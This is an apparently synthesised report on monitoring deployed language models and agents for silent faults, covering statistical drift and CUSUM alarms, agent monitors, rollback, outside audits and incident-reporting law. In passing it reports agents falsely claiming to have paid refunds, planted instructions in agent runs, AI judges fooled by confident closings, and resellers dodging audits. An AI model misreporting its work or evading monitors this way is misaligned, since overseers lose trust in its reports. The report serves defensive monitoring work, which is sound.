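After release, a developer can keep sending test questions with known answers through the same path as users' requests. In August 2025, such questions would have passed through Anthropic's faulty load balancer, and some would have reached the wrong servers. Each question should start a new conversation, because Anthropic's routing tended to keep a conversation on the same server. The questions take up capacity that could serve users, and they can't reveal faults that occur only in situations they don't imitate.

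A developer who records which server, region and product version handled each request can measure each group of requests separately. This can reduce the number of requests needed to find a fault from over a million to about 90. Requests can also be grouped by kind of task. When Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama with 8-bit weights, their test that pooled all the questions found no significant decline, but a test that looked for the worst-affected task found one. Pooling works better when a fault affects every task a little.

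A company that uses a model in hundreds of places may not be able to monitor each use separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes grouping uses by the ability they share. For example, one team could monitor summarising across the company and notice a weakness too rare to stand out in any one department. The paper concedes that a central team would respond less well to each department's needs.

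### A drift statistic

When a developer has no correct answers to compare with, it can at least check whether the output has changed. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with the *two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, applied to simple features of the text such as the number of words. For every length x, let F₁(x) be the share of the old answers with at most x words, and F₂(x) the same share for the new answers. The statistic D is the largest gap between them:

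D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose the shop compares 500 of the assistant's answers from a good week with 500 from today:

| Length | Good week | Today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 words | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Up to 100 words | 45% | 57% | 12 points |
| Up to 200 words | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Up to 400 words | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

If no other length has a larger gap, D is 0.12. For two samples of n and m answers, the usual limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm), which is 0.086 here. D is above this limit, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant may have a fault, or customers may be asking simpler questions. To rule out a change in the questions, the shop can give the assistant the same ones both times.

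The test takes little compute, but it can't distinguish a correct refund decision from a wrong one of the same length. Scores meant to measure quality can also mislead. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* replayed sessions in which models suddenly received the full conversation history and became much less accurate. In a typical GPT-4o-mini session, one quality score was higher after the change in about 73% of comparisons. The model's replies had become more alike and still read coherently. An alarm triggered by a fall in this score would have missed the loss of accuracy.

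### The cumulative-sum alarm

Daily variation can hide a small decline for weeks. Suppose the shop sends the assistant 1,000 test claims a day, drawn at random from a large pool, and the assistant normally gets 5% wrong. That is an average of 50 failures a day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. Then a fault raises the failure rate to 6%, or an average of 60 a day.

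A common alarm goes off when a day's failure count is more than three standard deviations above normal. Here the limit is 50 + 3 × 6.9 = 70.7, so the alarm needs 71 failures in one day. With the fault present, the chance of reaching 71 is about 8% a day, and the alarm takes about 12 days on average to go off. It treats each day separately, so ten days in a row with 62 failures would not set it off.

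The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from many days:

1. Choose a reference value halfway between the normal count and the count to detect, here 55.
2. Each day, subtract 55 from the number of failures and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero, so that a long good period can't cancel out a later fault.
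4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit, here 25.

With x for the day's failures and S for the running total, the rule is:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − 55)

Here is how the total might develop once the fault begins:

| Day | Failures | Failures − 55 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 63 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 51 | −4 | 7 |
| 4 | 65 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 59 | 4 | 21 |
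| 6 | 64 | 9 | 30 (alarm) |

No single day comes close to 71 failures. Any alarm can be made faster by lowering its limit, so a fair comparison has to include false alarms. These are approximate averages:

| Alarm | Time to detect a rise to 6% | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 71 or more failures in a day | 12 days | 14 months |
| 72 or more failures in a day | 15 days | 21 months |
| Cumulative sum (reference 55, limit 25) | 6 days | 2 years |

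When false alarms are about equally rare, the daily limit takes about two weeks and the cumulative sum about six days. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that, in theory, the cumulative sum approaches the shortest delay any detector can achieve when false alarms are very rare. This holds only if the developer has described normal and faulty behaviour correctly. In the paper's experiment on spotting made-up text, a version based on an unsuitable statistical model was far from optimal.

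The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how accurately the developer knows the normal failure rate. If the assistant normally gets 5.2% of the test claims wrong instead of the assumed 5%, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about every four months. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users, prompts and models keep changing, so a fixed estimate of the normal rate may become inaccurate. Running more alarms also raises the false-alarm rate, so a shop with one for each of 50 slices can expect a false alarm about every two weeks. Each slice would need its own 1,000 test claims a day to detect a fault this quickly.

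### Watching what agents do

An agent can do lasting damage in seconds, so a daily count of failures comes too late to prevent it. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, recommend recording each step an agent takes and setting automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls or repeated failed steps.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared two ways of doing this. A statistical monitor learned from successful runs what an agent's steps normally look like, and used a cumulative sum to detect departures from that pattern. The alternative was a set of fixed checks. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Dubey also measured an AI judge, on a separate set of runs:

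| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% (11 of 63 runs) |
| Recalculating totals | 60% | 0 of 63 runs |
| Recalculating totals and checking required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 runs |
| AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 55% | 5% |

Zero false alarms in 63 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Dubey also designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs. On 120 new tasks, the two checks together caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. They worked this well because each task had a total that software could recalculate. A shop can check in the same way whether a refund matches the order price, but not whether a customer's explanation is believable.

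The statistical monitor needs no such rule, but it has to be trained separately for each system. When Dubey trained it on one small model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Developers who change models often would have to keep collecting new examples of normal behaviour.

AI judges are especially bad at detecting when an agent wrongly reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as paying a refund. Advani tried five judges with several sets of instructions, and the best result was an area under the curve of 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges did poorly because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had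 finished. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better, but a shop can check whether the assistant paid a refund by looking at the payment record.

Meta has tested a monitor on its own programmers' coding agents. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) reports problems in about 29% of 42,920 sessions, mostly ignored instructions and failed tool calls. The monitor is a language model that reads the agent's record every few steps and sends the agent a correction when something looks wrong. The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's warnings to be right.

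After a single correction, the agent stopped the unwanted behaviour in 91% of cases, according to an AI judge. This figure overstates the effect of the correction, because some agents would have recovered without help. A 15-day trial that randomly split the traffic in half found modest gains. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and programmers had to step in 4.2% less often.

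Robots need similar alarms, but developers often have few recordings of failures to build them from. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore sets its alarm limit from successful runs. The limit changes during a task because some moments look riskier than others even in successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when two warnings agree, one based on what the robot observes and the other on its planned actions. If the two warnings were independent, and each had a 10% false-alarm rate and caught 80% of failures, requiring both would lower the false-alarm rate to 1% but catch only 64% of failures.

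An engineer who knows only that a robot is failing doesn't know what to repair. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a monitor could also identify the type of failure on a real robot. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three versions of the monitor were right 54% to 57% of the time in conditions like those in their training data, but only 13% to 22% of the time in new ones. An engineer therefore can't rely on the diagnosis in new conditions.

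### Limiting and reversing an agent's actions

After a monitor detects a fault, someone still has to remove the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent detected the fault in a third of them, but the response never removed the faulty data or assumption.

A developer can stop an agent before any step that it can't reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes, from reading data to steps such as sending information to outsiders. An action counts as fully reversible only if the system has saved the earlier state, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or used the change. Their software asks for approval unless an action only reads data or is fully reversible.

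They applied these rules to recorded runs, some of which contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do harm. The rules would have stopped the attack in all 29 runs where it had succeeded and the harmful action could be identified. A simpler rule that required approval before every change to data would have stopped 18. The difference came entirely from the fuller rules treating a visit to a website as a possible leak. The fuller rules would also have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, about 1.6 per run. At that rate, people may well start approving out of habit.

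Developers can reduce these requests by making more actions reversible. Before acting, every tool in *CoAgent* (2026) saves what it will need to undo the action, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. Payments and emails to outsiders can't be undone, so the software holds them until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

Even a reversible action may not reverse cleanly. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after an agent's edit, they also erased changes someone else had made since. Merging the versions instead kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph. In another test, the documented way to undo a step in Git failed to restore an unfinished merge. Developers will find such problems only if they practise a rollback under realistic conditions, with other people still working.

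A rollback can also cause new harm. For example, if a refund agent pays a customer and then crashes, the software might return it to a point before the payment. The agent may then write a slightly different payment request, which the bank treats as new and pays again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory, warns of this and recommends recording irreversible steps so that the system doesn't repeat them. Only 27 of those works include any means of rollback.

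When nothing outside the system has changed, returning to an earlier step can work well. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last point where the agent had gathered information, and told the agent which check had failed but not the right answer. The agents then succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 16% when they just retried. Over all 120 tasks, success rose from 52% to 73%.

### What Anthropic changed after its two cases

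After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguished a working system from a broken one, and would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters, such as Thai in an English answer, and promised better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy.

These measures suit the faults of 2025, but they would probably have caught little of what went wrong in Claude Code in 2026. The API worked normally throughout, so evaluations that sent complete requests to it would have found nothing. Evaluations run through Claude Code would have shown the effect of the lower effort setting, but Anthropic had already measured that effect and accepted it. A test would have found the bug that kept clearing the model's reasoning only if it left a session idle for more than an hour and then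 continued it. The harmful line in the system prompt had passed Anthropic's pre-release evaluations.

Better tools for handling complaints had the best chance of helping, since they don't require anyone to guess the fault in advance. In both cases, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. But in 2026 the company again struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

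The measures that Anthropic announced in April 2026 are aimed at the harness:

| Problem in 2026 | New measure | Would it probably have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Longer trial periods, broader evaluations and gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable | Perhaps, if early users had objected |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | Automated code review with access to more code; more staff on the exact public version | The review might have, with a model as capable as Opus 4.7 |
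| Length limit in the prompt | Broad evaluations on each model for every prompt change, and continued ablation | Yes, if they included the evaluation that later showed the 3% drop |

Having more staff use the public version might not have exposed the clearing bug, because it was also hidden in most sessions of that version. The new measures also don't clearly cover faults like those of 2025, since few engineers would have expected a routine load-balancing change to make the model less capable.

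## How can outsiders detect a fault, and who must report one?

A developer can compare one server with another and look up which settings were active on a given day, but a shop that rents a model for its refund assistant sees only the text it sends and the text it gets back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The model's name stays the same when the provider changes its chips, its sampling code or the precision of the weights. If the assistant starts refusing more claims, the shop has to find out whether its customers, its prompt or the provider's system changed.

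### Model equality testing

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. Some *quantise* the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits to save money, and others may get a sampling setting wrong. Anyone can download the weights, so an outsider can run a trusted copy and compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test:

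1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set had 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the provider and ten from the trusted copy, with the temperature at 1. That makes 250 answers from each.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, position by position. "Your claim is approved" and "Your claim was approved" match in three of four words, so their similarity is 0.75.
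4. Average the similarity of pairs from the trusted copy (A), pairs from the provider (B), and mixed pairs with one answer from each (C). The distance between the two sources is D = A + B − 2C.
5. Shuffle all 500 answers into two random groups many times and calculate D for each shuffle. If hardly any shuffle gives a D as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

Suppose A is 0.40, B is 0.44 and C is 0.36. Then D is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.12. If the provider ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.12, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time.

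In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantised models and models with a *watermark* (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) 77.4% of the time in the median case. It nearly always detected when one model had been substituted for another, except when the two were closely related, such as two sizes of Llama, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. At the 1% false-alarm rate they used, they would expect fewer than one false alarm across all 31 tests. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

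A difference in the text is not necessarily a fault, since a provider may have quantised the model on purpose and the customer may not mind. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. The detection test also needs a trusted copy of the model, which nobody outside the company has for a closed model such as Claude. An outsider can still compare this week's answers with last month's, but that won't reveal a fault that was already there last month.

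### Cheaper tests that notice smaller changes

Token probabilities contain much more information than the single token the software draws from them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the probabilities of up to 20 candidates. The probabilities vary slightly between requests because of rounding, so the method averages the logarithm of each token's probability over several requests and tests whether the averages have changed.

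On 290 slightly altered versions of small open-weight models, a test based on token probabilities had an area under the curve of 0.915, against 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the token probabilities the test needs.

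Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, which they call *border inputs*. If one token's score exceeds the other's by d, and no other token comes close, the software chooses it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

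where T is the temperature. In a perfect tie, d is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.9%. A prompt where one token leads by a wide margin would be useless, because at low temperatures that token wins every time both before and after the change.

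To find border inputs, the method sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps the prompts that produce different answers. On most commercial endpoints this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Tracking the border inputs afterwards costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

Both methods work best when a change affects every request. Anthropic's 2025 routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A tracker that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and a single odd answer would have looked like noise. Checking token probabilities may also miss a fault in the sampling code, because the software can calculate the probabilities correctly and then draw the wrong token.

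The tests can't identify the cause of a change either. The 2025 study tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers, not including Anthropic, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nobody outside these companies knows whether the changes were faults, repairs or routine updates.

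Resellers of model access may also secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer chose. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list, such as a number or a colour. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can help identify the model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For some models, however, even a minor change in settings causes a false alarm. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents, based on which tools they choose. A dishonest reseller could defeat such tests by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

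### Replaying an answer

An auditor who has the weights can check individual tokens. Many serving programs draw a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. A starting number called a *seed* determines all the random numbers, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) feeds a provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one the copy would have drawn. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider works correctly. When a token doesn't match, the method measures how far its total falls below that of the copy's choice, because rounding produces small gaps and a real fault often produces large ones.

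The method recognised weights quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also planted a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random from the top candidates. They detected it in Llama 3.1 8B from a modest number of tokens. With a larger Qwen model, their standard detection score missed the mildest version of the bug when they also had to allow for harmless differences between types of chip. A detection score that gave more weight to rare, large mismatches worked better.

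Replay seems well suited to faults like Anthropic's top-k bug, in which the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. But only Anthropic, or an auditor it gave access to, could use replay on Claude. Outsiders can use it on open-weight models, and they don't need the seed if they set the temperature to zero.

### Developers who check their own resellers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes their weights and gets blamed when other companies run them badly. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of odd benchmark results to wrong sampling settings. The company also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies, and feared that users would mistake engineering faults for weaknesses of the model.

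EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes Moonshot AI's check of Kimi K2, which sends the same prompts to each vendor and compares when the model calls a tool and whether the call has the right format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from November 15, 2025, in which the company's own service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks' made 1,703. All of Fireworks' calls had the correct format, so a test of format alone would have missed that Fireworks' service made 13% fewer calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the check to debug tool calls in the serving program vLLM. It recommends using newer versions of the templates that turn a conversation into input for the model.

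Moonshot's later version has six tests. They include long mathematics problems because short ones can miss faults in the model's stored working data. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The company gives vendors early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and says it will publish the vendors' results.

### Public trackers and users' own records

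Public trackers run the same benchmark every day and publish the scores. *Did They Nerf Claude?* gives Claude models 50 difficult science questions twice a day. Another tracker has Claude Code attempt 50 programming tasks a day, which would cost $100 to $150 at API prices.

In January 2026, Hacker News users were discussing a decline on the programming tracker when Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, confirmed a fault in the harness. Anthropic had introduced it on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. This is the closest any of these methods seems to have come to detecting a fault before its developer announced it. But Anthropic had already fixed the fault by then, and the decline may have had another cause.

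A co-author of the benchmark objected in the same discussion that 50 tasks a day were too few. Suppose Claude Code normally completes 55% of them. During a two-day fault, the tracker makes 100 attempts, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting the fault if the success rate fell by about 14 percentage points. The co-author suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With five runs a day, a fall of about 2.5 points would be enough, but the tracker would cost 30 times as much.

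Some users have better data than the trackers because they keep records of their own work. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported in early April 2026 that Stellar Laurenzo had searched months of logs and concluded that Claude had become worse at complex engineering since February. Laurenzo was right that something was wrong, but the earliest of the three changes Anthropic blamed in its April 23 explanation dates from March 4. Boris of the Claude Code team (bcherny) replied that a February change had only hidden the model's reasoning from the screen. The logs may have reflected both real faults and other changes.

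Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with ultimately making it possible to find and fix the problems.

| Method | What an outsider needs | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted copy or older answers | Under $1 per audit | Most quantised or watermarked versions |
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them | 14 cents a year with hourly samples | One step of further training |
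| Border inputs | Text only | About 1/30 of earlier text-only tests | Similarly small changes |
| Choices from a list | Text and access to the official service | 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit | A substituted model |
| Replay | The weights, plus the seed or temperature zero | Computing time for the trusted copy | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens |
| Moonshot's vendor check | The official results | 15 hours on 16 GPUs | Wrong settings, faulty tool calls, lower accuracy |
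| Daily programming benchmark | A subscription or API access | $100 to $150 a day at API prices | A drop of about 14 points over two days |

The most sensitive tests show only that something changed. Benchmarks can show whether the answers got worse, but only if quality drops a lot. An outsider with little money can use a cheap test and run a benchmark only when that test detects a change, as Chauvin and colleagues suggested in 2025.

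### Reporting duties as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. The provider must also report *serious incidents* to the authorities. High-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential services, but not ordinary shop refunds.

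These duties will have little practical effect for another year. Amendments to the act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting dates for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. The rules were delayed because the necessary standards and support have to be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). If one company develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office will supervise the system and receive the incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

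Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose a "systemic risk", have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of *frontier models* to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March brought it into line with California's law and put the Department of Financial Services in charge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But New York allows 72 hours for a report, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

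The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. Its reporting rules are much older than current AI systems.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
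| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Injury or death from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
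| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | A critical safety incident, much as in California | 72 hours |
| FDA device reporting | Manufacturer | Possible role in a death or serious injury; a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

### Do these duties cover a silent fault?

Anthropic's routing error of 2025 made answers worse for weeks but caused no known injury. None of the rules in the table would have required Anthropic to report it, even if all of them had been in force, and the company published its postmortems voluntarily. Bad code and wrong answers count as a serious incident under the EU act only if they lead to one of the listed harms, and they fall far short of a critical safety incident as California and New York define it.

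The answer changes if the same fault affects a medical device. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading program sends some scans to a wrongly configured server and misses tumours for three weeks, but doctors happen to catch each one. The FDA's rules would require the manufacturer to report this, because the malfunction could seriously injure a patient if it happened again. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, which is close to this report's definition of an execution failure. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, although their staff may be the first to notice one.

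From December 2027, the EU act could cover a silent fault in a hiring program. If the fault made the program reject older applicants unlawfully, the breach of their rights would be a serious incident even though nobody was physically hurt. If it only made the rankings less accurate, the provider would probably not have to report it. But if the program no longer met the act's requirements, the provider would still have to correct it and inform the companies using it. When the European Commission proposed the amendments, it said it was preparing guidance on incident reporting, which may help with borderline cases.

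A reporting deadline also has no effect until somebody notices the fault. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description of New York's 72-hour limit as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation into its routing error, and even a 72-hour rule that covered such faults would have made no difference during that time. The EU's monitoring duty is more useful here because it requires providers to look for problems, although NIST's 2026 report lists many reasons why that is difficult.

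Members of the public will be able to report incidents in New York too. According to IRMI, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A customer whose tests show that a model has got worse would have no reasons to give for calling that a critical safety incident. Aviation has a confidential system that accepts reports of errors that hurt nobody, but neither state law has an equivalent. The customer can still write to the provider, but may get as little response as Chauvin and colleagues got from the companies they contacted in 2025.
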